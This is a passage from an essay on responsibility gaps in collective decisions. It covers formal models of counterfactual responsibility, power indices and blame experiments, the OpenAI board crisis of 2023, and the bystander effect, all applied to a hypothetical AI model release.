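The idea goes back to a principle the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle fails. The formal definition is also much stronger than the principle. It requires the power to guarantee a different outcome, and it makes that power sufficient for responsibility, whereas under the principle having an alternative is only necessary.

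*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates the definition with three factories and three lakes. Factory F1 must dump its waste in lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. Dead fish in any lake count as harm, so a factory can't claim to have prevented harm by moving it to another lake.

If the factories choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee that all the fish survive. Whatever F1 does, F2 and F3 might both choose lake C, and the other two factories are in the same position. So no factory is counterfactually responsible, whichever lake is poisoned.

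Now suppose the factories choose in order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. Six of the eight possible outcomes are harmful.

| F1 | F2 | F3 | Fish | Responsible, with three owners | Responsible, if one company owns F2 and F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | Die | F3 | The company |
| A | B | C | Live | – | – |
| A | C | A | Die | Nobody | The company |
| A | C | C | Die | Nobody | The company |
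| B | B | A | Die | Nobody | The company |
| B | B | C | Die | Nobody | The company |
| B | C | A | Live | – | – |
| B | C | C | Die | F3 | The company |

F3 is responsible in two of the harmful outcomes, because it could see that one of its two lakes was still safe and chose the other. In the remaining four, F2's choice had already made harm certain, so F3 couldn't have prevented it. F2 isn't counterfactually responsible either, because even if it had left F3 a safe option, it couldn't have made F3 take it.

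Common ownership can close this gap, depending on which factories have the same owner. A company that owns F2 and F3 can wait for F1's choice and then send the other two loads to the two unused lakes, so it could have prevented every harmful outcome. A company that owns F1 and F2 still depends on F3's choice, so the same four outcomes remain in the gap. Owning F1 and F3 doesn't help either, because F2 can still send its load to the lake F1 used.

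Mohsen and Naumov treat the company that owns two factories as a single agent. For an individualist, common ownership closes the gap only if one person in the company controls both choices. If each factory has its own manager and they don't consult each other, the company can save the fish but neither manager can, so the gap remains within the company.

Having people decide in sequence doesn't always prevent a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe American states in which a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. In practice the board decides first. If it refuses to support an innocent man, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have saved him alone, since the governor might have refused. So neither is counterfactually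 responsible for his death. If the governor decided first, the same gap would appear whenever the governor refused. An AI company would have the same problem if its chief executive and its board both had to agree before a dangerous model could be withdrawn.

### More than one person who could have stopped it

Mohsen and Naumov also ask how to arrange decisions so that several parties could each have prevented any given harm. They define peer *k*-oversight as an arrangement in which at least *k* parties are counterfactually responsible for each harmful outcome. If *k* is 1, this means only that there is no gap.

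In their example of two-oversight, six factories take turns dumping one load each into one of three lakes, and four loads in one lake kill its fish. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Each lake is within reach of two factories from each group. Either agent can protect all the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other agent can add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three. If the fish in a lake die, either agent could have prevented it.

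Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* parties can too. The proof uses something like a safety margin, a number that falls to zero at a harmful outcome. No single decision can lower the margin by more than one, and whoever makes a decision always has an option that doesn't lower it. If the margin starts at *k* or more, one party can control all the decisions made when the margin is 1, another those made when it is 2, and so on up to *k*. The margin must pass through each of these levels to reach zero, so harm requires every party to make a choice it could have avoided.

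The desired level of oversight may be impossible to achieve. In the example with three factories, no division of control achieves two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov give an efficient algorithm for checking whether a level is achievable, but it needs a complete map of the possible decisions. If 20 people each make one yes-or-no choice, that map must cover more than a million combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that when the rules come as a short formula instead, checking whether a particular arrangement has a gap is, in general, computationally very hard.

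For harmful releases, the simplest way to achieve two-oversight is to give two people a veto. Anthropic's rules do not specify whether its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer each have one. If either can block a deployment alone, both are counterfactually responsible for a harmful release. If they decide at the same time and blocking requires both of them, neither is counterfactually responsible for it.

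Mohsen and Naumov think their arrangement can protect against unreliable AI agents. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, because the other can still prevent the harm. But the other agent must also notice that it needs to act and be willing to do so. Two copies of the same model might have the same blind spot, so neither would use its power to prevent the harm. Two executives with vetoes might also fail to act, because each assumes that the other has read the report.

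Jiang and Naumov count it as a defect if two parties are responsible for the same harm, though Naumov is an author of both papers. They call this "diffusion of responsibility" and say that it often leads to a "circle of blame" in which each party blames the other. Their definition only counts how many parties had the power to prevent the harm, and a theorem can't show whether people are less careful when others share that power.

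### Being responsible for the gap

Another way to close gaps is to ask who could have prevented the gap itself. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of a conference submission that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If not, there is a gap at the first level, but the chair is responsible for that gap, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, there is a gap at the second level too.

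Their more formal example has three factories on one river. Each has 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 would kill the fish. The factories decide in the order A, B, C whether to pollute. If only C pollutes, C is counterfactually responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A holds back and B pollutes, nobody is counterfactually responsible, since B couldn't have stopped C from polluting. But by holding back, B could have made sure that C would be responsible for any harm, so B has second-order responsibility. If A pollutes, A has third-order responsibility by the same reasoning.

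Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th level or below, provided the harm was avoidable at the start. No responsibility gap therefore lasts beyond the *n*th level in such a group.

The idea fits a common complaint about organisations, that nobody had the job. If the release went wrong because nobody had to check that tests ran in full, the next question is who could have given someone that job. This seems a better question than which of the seven made the harm certain, because it leads to the people who designed the procedure.

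Jiang and Naumov present their approach as an alternative to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. If A holds back and both B and C pollute, that group is B and C together, who may each blame the other. Second-order responsibility falls on B alone. This answer is tidier, but C also chose to pollute the river, and it's not obvious why B's choice should make C's any better.

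The formal definition has an even odder consequence when A pollutes and the other two don't. A's waste alone kills the fish, and most people would say A is to blame. Yet under the definition, A isn't counterfactually responsible in the ordinary, first-order sense, because B or C might have killed the fish anyway. A's responsibility is only third-order, two steps removed from the harm. In this case, the gap at the first level comes from an excuse nobody should accept, that others were free to do the same wrong.

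### What the models prove

The theorems are correct about who had the power to prevent a harm. But they support the argument for a responsibility gap only if people without that power deserve no blame, and the case of the lone polluter shows that such people can deserve blame. Mohsen and Naumov recognise this difficulty and imagine three people who all vote, by secret ballot, to kill a cat. None of them could have saved the cat alone, but most people would hold all three responsible.

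They also describe another test, under which a party is responsible if its action removed the last chance of avoiding the harm. By that test, the first factory example has no gap even with separate owners, because F2 removed the last chance in four of the six harmful outcomes and F3 in the other two. So whether there is a gap can depend on how responsibility is defined, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

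In the release example, the strict definition makes only the chief executive responsible, who could have refused to sign. A committee member could not have stopped the release alone, and even the whole committee could only recommend. The training lead could have run the full test but could not have made anyone act on the result. So there is no gap, but Thompson would dislike the reason, which amounts to blaming whoever is at the top.

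Adding a condition about knowledge doesn't change this. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, discuss a man who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have drawn the other one, but we can't blame him for the outcome because he didn't know which choice would lead to it. They therefore consider a version of the definition in which people must also know how to prevent the outcome. The chief executive did know how, since an unreleased model can't harm the public, but she may have had no good reason to think she should refuse. The power to prevent a harm is one of the four conditions for blame, and investigators would still have to decide whether she should have asked about the test.

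Naumov and Tao also consider yes-or-no decision procedures in which everyone can see the earlier choices. They show that such a procedure has no gap if and only if, however it unfolds, one person can at some point guarantee either answer. They call this an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean who could decide a question herself gives it to a committee of three. She is counterfactually responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members never are.

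This gives some support to the proposal that each decision should have one owner, since an owner who can say both yes and no has the required power. But if a company worries only about harmful releases, a veto is enough. It needs an owner with both powers only if it also wants someone to answer for wrongly holding back a useful model. Under the American rule for launching Minuteman II missiles, for example, the president must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. Any of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens, but nobody is responsible for a failure to launch.

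### A less demanding test

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use a test closer to everyday blame. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she acted autonomously, her action helped cause it, and she had an alternative that was less likely to make her one of its causes. She can be responsible even if she couldn't have prevented the outcome.

An action counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose all three members of the safety committee vote for release, and two votes are enough. No single vote was needed, but each was a necessary part of a pair that was enough. A vote against release would have been less likely to help cause it. So all three members are responsible for the recommendation, and none of them can excuse herself by saying that the other two would have outvoted her.

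Even so, some gaps in responsibility remain. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to guess between two equally likely places, and they guess differently. Neither had a choice that made missing each other less likely, so neither is responsible for it. Something similar could happen if two evaluators each had time to test for only one danger and by chance chose the same one. In a real company, we would probably blame them for not talking to each other, an option the example leaves out.

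Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of procedures, if nobody is a dictator, the only way to avoid gaps is to let responsibility fragment, so that people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chairman, who voted for Ben, breaks the tie in Ben's favour. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chairman is responsible for both features.

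In the release example, the training lead might be responsible for the danger going undetected, the head of product for the hurry, and the committee for the recommendation. Someone would then be responsible for each feature of the release, though perhaps no one would be responsible for all of them together. The blame that seems to be missing could be divided among these people.

Braham and van Hees (2009) called conclusions such as Pettit's "too quick" in an earlier draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They have a good answer to people who say their own contribution made no difference. They have less to say about Pettit's other excuses, because their models assume that people know the outcome of each combination of choices, and the later paper also assumes that every alternative could reasonably be expected of someone. In the release example, the committee didn't know about the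 shortened test, and the training lead was under deadline pressure. Braham and van Hees's definitions also don't measure how much blame anyone deserves, so they can't show that seven modest faults add up to a grave one.

The most defensible conclusion is that a gap in blame seldom arises just because many people took part. If there is a gap, it is because their ignorance or the pressure on them was a good excuse. Investigators have to check this case by case, and may find that whoever kept people ignorant or set the deadline is to blame. If they find nobody to blame, an individualist has to accept that the remaining harm was bad luck, while someone who believes in group agents can still ask whether the company had the information and control to do better.

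### Does AI create a gap of its own?

Some philosophers think AI creates a responsibility gap that has nothing to do with the number of people involved. As *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* explains, Andreas Matthias argued two decades ago that systems that learn for themselves can do things their programmers could not have foreseen. The programmers then can't be blamed, and neither can the system, because it isn't a moral agent.

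In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that this supposed new gap reduces to older problems. If an AI system is a moral agent that can be responsible, he thinks we should understand it in the same way as a responsible collective agent. If it is a moral agent that can't be responsible, or not a moral agent at all, he thinks we are left with the many-hands problem. He does find some things new about AI. People now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and the systems have a greater impact because there are so many of them in so many places.

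Much of this is persuasive. AI systems usually have many makers, and Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point out that individuals also have trouble knowing what they are doing and controlling it, although AI can make both problems worse. But reducing responsibility gaps to the many-hands problem is harder to accept when a system has only one maker. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, which also traces gaps to the number of people involved, compares AI with the Golem, the clay figure that Rabbi Loew brings to life in a Jewish legend, and notes that the Golem has a single maker. If the rabbi couldn't have foreseen what the Golem would do, the many-hands problem can't explain why it is hard to blame him.

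One could reply that the rabbi is to blame for taking the risk of making something he knew he couldn't predict. This is often a good reply, but it denies that there is a responsibility gap rather than showing that the gap is only a problem of many hands. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility.

The release example fits Llorca Albareda's view, because the company missed the risk by failing to combine what its staff knew. If instead the full test had run and found nothing, because the danger appeared only once millions of people were using the model, combining what the seven people knew would not have revealed it. Decision records and better communication would have helped in the first case, but in the second the company would have needed better tests, a smaller first release or a decision to wait.

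Even then, the seven could have known that their tests might miss dangers of this kind. If they did, they released the model knowing that they couldn't measure some of the risk, and it would be fair to ask who decided to accept it. The answer might again be that the evaluator mentioned it, the committee thought it tolerable and the chief executive relied on the committee. So the reduction may hold for most AI companies after all, though at an earlier stage, because several people had a part in deciding to release a model whose actions nobody could have predicted.

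## How responsibility should be divided when influence is unequal

The seven people in the release example had different amounts and kinds of influence. The committee members had votes. The head of product had some control of the agenda, because setting the release date also sets everyone else's deadlines. The training lead and the evaluator controlled information, because the people above them knew only what these two told them about the test. A fourth kind of influence is the power to withhold work. None of the seven used it, but a company can't release a model if enough of its engineers refuse to prepare it.

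An organisational chart shows who has a vote and sometimes who sets the agenda, but it seldom shows who controls information or whose departure would stop the work. Votes can also be a misleading measure of influence. Anyone who divides blame according to the chart is therefore likely to get it wrong.

### Votes are not the same as power

Suppose three shareholders have 4, 3 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 5 to pass. The two smaller shareholders have equal influence, because either can pass a proposal with the largest shareholder, but the two of them have only 4 votes between them. This is a reason not to divide responsibility in proportion to votes.

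The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. To calculate it, one lists every combination of voters that could pass a proposal and counts how often each voter is critical, meaning that the proposal would fail without her.

| Who votes in favour | Total votes | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of 4 and 3 | 7 | Both |
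| Holders of 4 and 1 | 5 | Both |
| All three | 8 | Only the holder of 4 |

The largest shareholder is critical three times and the others once each, so the index gives them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Votes and power can differ even more. Banzhaf studied a county board in New York whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He believed that a proposal needed 16 votes to pass. Under that rule, any two of the first three members could pass a proposal and no proposal could pass without two of them, so the last three members had no power. He seems to have been wrong about the number required, but his arithmetic is right for a threshold of 16.

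The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although real directors have allies and habits. It also leaves out who wrote the proposal and what the voters knew about it. Its more basic limitation for assigning blame is that it describes power before anyone votes, so it gives the same figure to a director who supported a reckless release and to an equally powerful one who opposed it.

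### How far was each voter from being pivotal?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure of what people did. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no voter was pivotal, but it would be strange to say that nobody's vote helped to cause the result. Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it had some of the others voted differently. A voter's degree of responsibility is then

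1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make her pivotal. With 11 votes to 0, five others would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one of the remaining six, so each voter's degree is 1/6. With 6 votes to 5, each of the six is already pivotal and has a degree of 1. The five on the losing side have a degree of 0.

If the safety committee in the release example recommends release by three votes to none, each member's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The excuse that the other two would have outvoted her therefore reduces her responsibility but doesn't remove it. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total. The six voters who win by one vote each have a degree of 1, so a court can't use the degrees to decide how to split a fine.

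Under this measure, if a committee member votes for release instead of against it, her colleagues' degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. An executive could likewise lower everyone's degree for a bad decision by asking more people to approve it. The measure reasonably describes how much depended on each vote, but it's a poor guide to how much each voter has to answer for. Kutz's complicity principle avoids this problem by making people accountable whatever their influence.

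Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the measure naive and shows that it works poorly when votes are unequal. In his example, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the same candidate. If neither can split their votes, the larger voter's degree of responsibility is 1 and the smaller voter's is 0. If both can, the smaller voter's degree rises to 1/2, because their 3 votes would decide the outcome if the larger voter split 4–4. The smaller voter's degree would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand.

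One fix Halpern considers is to give the larger voter more weight, so that changing that vote counts as a bigger change. Another is to count how many of the possible changes would make someone pivotal. Only three of the eight ways the larger voter could change votes would make the smaller voter pivotal, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility would be 3/8. But Halpern doubts that weights capture everything. If a third voter with 10 votes opposes these two, they win 11 to 10, and many people would hold both fully responsible even though one has far fewer votes.

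### Adding what people knew

The measure works for any cause, not only votes. In the release example, the chief executive has a degree of 1, because the harm would not have happened if she had refused to sign. The training lead also has a degree of 1 if the company would have acted on the results of a full test. To distinguish between them, we need to consider what each knew.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her expected degree of responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thinks they are all equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can also use what someone should have believed.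 A doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame based on what she believed, but may have a great deal based on what she should have believed, if the danger was well documented.

Invented numbers can illustrate this for the release example. Suppose anyone who knew about both the shortened test and the warning sign should have put the chance of serious harm at 20 per cent. The chief executive could have learned both facts by asking, so her degree of blame is 0.2. A committee member who expected a unanimous vote, and expected the chief executive to follow it, has half that, 0.1. When the training lead cut the test, there was no warning yet, so the lead should perhaps have put the chance of harm at 5 per cent, which gives a degree of blame of 0.05. Letting others believe that the test was complete was a separate act that would need its own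 calculation.

This calculation is one way to weigh an executive's failure to ask against a subordinate's decision to cut a test, which Collins's theory leaves to judgement. But setting the percentages still takes judgement, and the people involved would disagree about them. If the calculation used only what the chief executive actually believed, she could also lower her blame by discouraging bad news. Using what she should have known removes most of that advantage.

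Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives. They say that President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that we would also have to consider what else he could have done to judge whether he acted wrongly. We would have to consider a chief executive's alternatives too, because refusing to sign is easy if it means a week's delay and much harder if it means closing the company.

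### Whom do people blame?

People don't calculate any of this when they assign blame. *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, 2015) reports experiments designed to find the rules of thumb they use instead. The first experiment had 96 participants. In each round, five people divided about £25 between themselves and the other participants. The five had unequal votes, and one of them, chosen at random, proposed a division. If it passed, the other participants could deduct money from each of the five at no cost to themselves. In the main version, they knew who had made the proposal and how many votes each of the five had, but not how anyone had voted.

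When the division was unfair, they mostly punished the proposer. They considered how many votes people had in only 24 per cent of all their decisions, and in about half of those they considered only who had the most. In one version, the five voters had 53, 29, 10, 6 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 51 to pass. A proposer with 2 votes received about 20 per cent of the deductions, while someone with 2 votes who hadn't made the proposal received almost none. The person with 53 votes received about 85 per cent even when someone else had made the proposal.

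In the first experiment, nobody received anything if three proposals in a row failed, which put pressure on the others to accept. To test whether participants blamed the proposer because they had worked out that the rules gave the proposer an advantage, Duch and colleagues ran an experiment with 24 people. It compared that kind of rule with one under which a failed proposal led to an equal division. Proposers had less leverage under the second rule, but participants punished them just as much. In a third experiment, 1,004 people in the UK guessed how five people with unequal votes had divided £30 between two charities. Their guesses were closer to what the proposer wanted. Having the most votes had some effect, but otherwise the number of votes made no clear difference.

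The people who ignored small differences in votes were often right. In the most equal version, the five had 23, 21, 20, 19 and 17 votes. Any three could pass a proposal and no two could, so all five had equal power on the Banzhaf index. But participants gave no extra blame to someone for having a veto. Duch and colleagues suggest that people see making a proposal as an action and not using a veto as a mere omission. If people judge AI companies the same way, an executive who could have blocked a dangerous release but stayed silent may escape much of the blame she deserves.

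In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) let participants see every vote. Five voters voted one after another on how to divide 50 points among themselves and five recipients. In one choice, the fair division gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. Three votes decided the outcome. Depending on the version, recipients could pay a small amount to punish the voters, to reward them, or to do either. Each version had 30 voters and 30 recipients.

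How someone had voted explained more of the punishments and rewards than any other factor. When recipients could only punish, they took the most from the voter whose vote settled an unfair result. That voter lost 1.52 points on average, against 1.18 for the first person to vote for the unfair division and 0.99 for the second. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. If the unfair division wins by three votes to two, all three of its supporters are pivotal and equally responsible under Chockler and Halpern's measure, but recipients seem to have cared about who made the result final. This extra punishment disappeared when recipients could also reward, and half of those who could only punish punished little or not at all, so the average doesn't show that recipients shared a standard.

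The voters seem to have anticipated this blame. Anselm and colleagues had also asked them to choose a division alone, with no possibility of punishment or reward. When voters who had preferred the unfair division in that choice came third, after two others had voted for it, they voted for it in only 51 per cent of their decisions. By voting against it, they could leave the deciding vote to the next person.

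Two differences may explain why people blamed the proposer heavily in one set of experiments but gave no extra blame to the first voter in another. Unlike the first voter in a sequence, a proposer chooses the options. Participants in the first set also couldn't see the votes, so the proposal was the only visible act. In the release example, the person who drafts the committee's recommendation is more like the proposer than whoever speaks first in its meeting is.

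Companies also separate making decisions from carrying them out. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues gave 144 people an account of an oil spill based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, with the companies' names changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average blame ratings were 79 for the company that made the decisions about the rig, 61 for the company that installed it and 46 for the company that owned it. When they had to divide the blame among the three, they gave 44 per cent to the deciding company, 32 to the installer and 22 to the owner. An American court had divided the blame for the real spill 67, 30 and 3.

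This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the deciding company in the story also failed to activate a safety device that could have prevented the spill, and some of its extra blame may have been for that. Two further experiments avoid this problem by using a chairman who made a decision and a vice president who carried it out. In the larger one, with 164 people, the chairman's average responsibility score was 73 when the decision harmed the environment and 29 when it helped. The vice president's averages were 64 and 54. Gantman and colleagues conclude that people judge those who carry out decisions less in moral terms, but they say their work doesn't address the role of power, which decision-makers often have. When the decision caused harm, the vice president was still held nearly as responsible as the chairman, despite following orders.

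Nobody in these experiments could influence the outcome by hiding information from the other decision-makers or by stopping work. Both kinds of influence mattered at OpenAI in November 2023.

### How OpenAI's board lost

A non-profit with a six-member board then controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Three of the members worked for OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Microsoft had promised to invest about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

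On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

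The four directors who removed Altman had one vote each, and four votes are the smallest majority of six, so all four were pivotal and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But their influence was not equal. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023. Sutskever could choose when to raise the matter, which gave him some control of the agenda.

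He also had a lot of control over information. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the outside directors' request, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He hadn't shown it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. This is one participant's recollection two years later, but it suggests that three of the four votes rested heavily on material from two executives.

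The outside directors already depended on executives for information. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were supposed to supervise the person who had the most control over what they knew. OpenAI's new board rejected her account and pointed to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale.

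According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached these conclusions.

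The employees had no vote, but they could leave, and Microsoft's offer made it believable that they would. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to cheer, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He also recalled that when executives warned that the company would be destroyed, Toner told them its destruction could be consistent with its mission. A threat to stop work has force only over people who want the work to continue. The directors could still legally refuse, but that might have left them with hardly any staff.

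Each employee's responsibility for the board giving in looks tiny on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If the board would have given in to 400 signatures and the letter had exactly 700, 300 people would have had to withdraw before any one signature mattered, so each signatory's degree of responsibility is 1/301. If the threat would have failed without Microsoft's offer, Microsoft's degree is 1. Nobody knows the real threshold, and some signatures must have counted for more than others, since losing a few senior researchers could have done more damage than losing a hundred other people.

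### What shares would each account give?

An individualist would examine the two decisions separately. The directors answer for how they dismissed Altman, including, if the review was right, acting hastily and without an inquiry. Executives answer for the accuracy of what they told the board. The signatories answer for trying to reverse a decision whose reasons they didn't know, but they have a fairly good excuse if, as their letter complained, the directors had provided no written evidence despite many requests. The directors made the staff less blameworthy by withholding their reasons, and probably made their own defeat more likely.

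French's theory, which holds the company itself responsible, counts both Altman's dismissal and the agreement to bring him back as OpenAI's own acts, because the board followed its procedure each time. The employees' letter was not an act of the company, although it did more than any vote to determine what the company did next. In December 2023, reading OpenAI's constitution alone would have taught someone little about how the company made its most important decisions.

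List and Pettit's distinction between designers, members and enactors is more helpful. The signatories showed that together they could replace most of the board, so they were designers as well as members. This gives ordinary staff a larger share of responsibility than their job titles suggest. But Microsoft's responsibility is harder to explain in terms of membership. It had no seat on the board and no role in the company's procedures, so Collins's membership duties wouldn't apply to it, yet it may have had more influence on the result than any employee.

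If the board had named one director as the owner of the dismissal, outsiders would have known sooner whom to ask for reasons, but that would not have settled who was responsible. The director would have had authority over the chief executive's job but almost none over the people on whom the company's value depended. Braham and van Hees would expect responsibility to fragment in such a case. The directors would answer for the sudden dismissal, the staff and Microsoft for the reversal, and perhaps all of them for leaving the board less independent of the chief executive.

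### Should influence determine blame, duty or both?

Influence is a better guide for assigning duties than for assigning blame. Under Persson and Hedlund's ability principle, people who can do more have greater responsibility, and we can often tell beforehand who they will be. A measure of power like the Banzhaf index is the right kind of tool for this purpose, even if it covers only votes.

Blame depends on what people did with their influence. A director who uses a decisive vote to stop a reckless release has as much influence as one who uses it to approve the release, but deserves no blame. Influence matters to blame indirectly, because it determines how much we could have expected of someone and which excuses they have. In the release example, the evaluator might be able to say that nobody would have listened to her, but the chief executive can't. The evaluator would still be to blame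 if she had hidden the warning.

A person's share of responsibility should depend on how far she fell short of what her influence required of her. On this standard, people with little influence can still deserve a good deal of blame if they neglect something easy. The head of product could have told the committee in one sentence that the date was flexible. People with great influence can also do their duty even if the decision goes against them. A director who loses a vote after clearly presenting the evidence has done most of what she could.

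One objection is that people may not know how much influence they have. Before the letter, few of OpenAI's employees can have known that they could overrule the board, and Sutskever evidently didn't. We can't blame them for failing to use a power they had no reason to suspect they had. But directors and staff of AI companies can no longer claim ignorance, since they have seen employees overrule a board. Directors who plan to dismiss a chief executive now have a duty to consider whether the staff will accept it, and to prepare an explanation.

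Having influence can also create a duty to hold back. Even if Microsoft could undo the decision of a board that its investment agreement had left in charge, that didn't justify doing so whenever it thought the board was wrong. The board was independent of investors so that it could make decisions they disliked. An investor in that position should at least find out why the board acted before making it easy for the staff to leave. Microsoft could reply that it offered the staff jobs to keep the team together, and that the directors had told it almost nothing. That would be a reasonable defence of responding quickly, but a weaker defence of the outcome, in which a board meant to be independent had to give way to people who had never heard its case.

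## Whether shared responsibility makes people more or less careful

How a company divides responsibility affects what people do before anything goes wrong, however fair the division is. Pettit expects people who share their company's blame to improve the company, while Li and Schnedler's model predicts that a team whose members are all responsible may leave the work undone. Experiments can test both claims.

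Researchers have studied several different things under the name of shared responsibility. One is acting in a group, where other people could also do the job or spoil it. Another is being told that one shares responsibility, which depends only on what the company says. A third is facing a shared penalty, which means losing something if the group fails. The committee members in the release example already act in a group. The company could also tell them that safety is everyone's responsibility, or cut all three bonuses after a bad release. It could do either without the other. Evidence about one of these things is therefore a poor guide to the others.

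### Helping when others could help

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York and that none of them had called the police. The report later proved to be greatly exaggerated, but it led the psychologists Darley and Latané to ask whether the presence of other witnesses makes people less likely to help. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) gave three reasons why it might. The duty to help doesn't fall on any one witness, any blame for doing nothing would be shared, and each witness can assume that somebody else has already acted.

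Darley and Latané had each student sit alone in a room and talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. Every voice the student heard was a recording. During the seizure, she couldn't hear or speak to anyone else who might be listening. Darley and Latané timed how long she took to leave the room and report it.

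| Bystanders, including the participant | Number tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Chance that at least one would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column applies a formula that Darley and Latané used, 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, where *P* is the chance that each of *n* bystanders reports in time. Each person was much less likely to report in a larger group, but the victim's chance of getting help by the time the voice cut out was nearly the same. Help was slower to come from larger groups, though. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds the victim would have had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and none from a group of five.

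The numbers are small (31 per cent is four people out of 13), but the participants' behaviour and comments afterwards are also informative. Many of those who had stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Participants who thought others were listening said that this had made no difference to them. They were wrong about themselves, so survey answers from AI staff about whether shared responsibility made them less careful would be weak evidence.

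Later work confirmed the bystander effect but found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster, and when the bystanders knew each other. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined security-camera footage of real public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), at least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did.

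The effect may be weaker in a company than among strangers in a laboratory, because colleagues know each other. But the warning sign in the release example was harder to recognize as an emergency than a street fight is, because it came in a report with a caveat. People who are unsure whether anything is wrong have more reason to wait and see what others do.

### Eight people and eight mice

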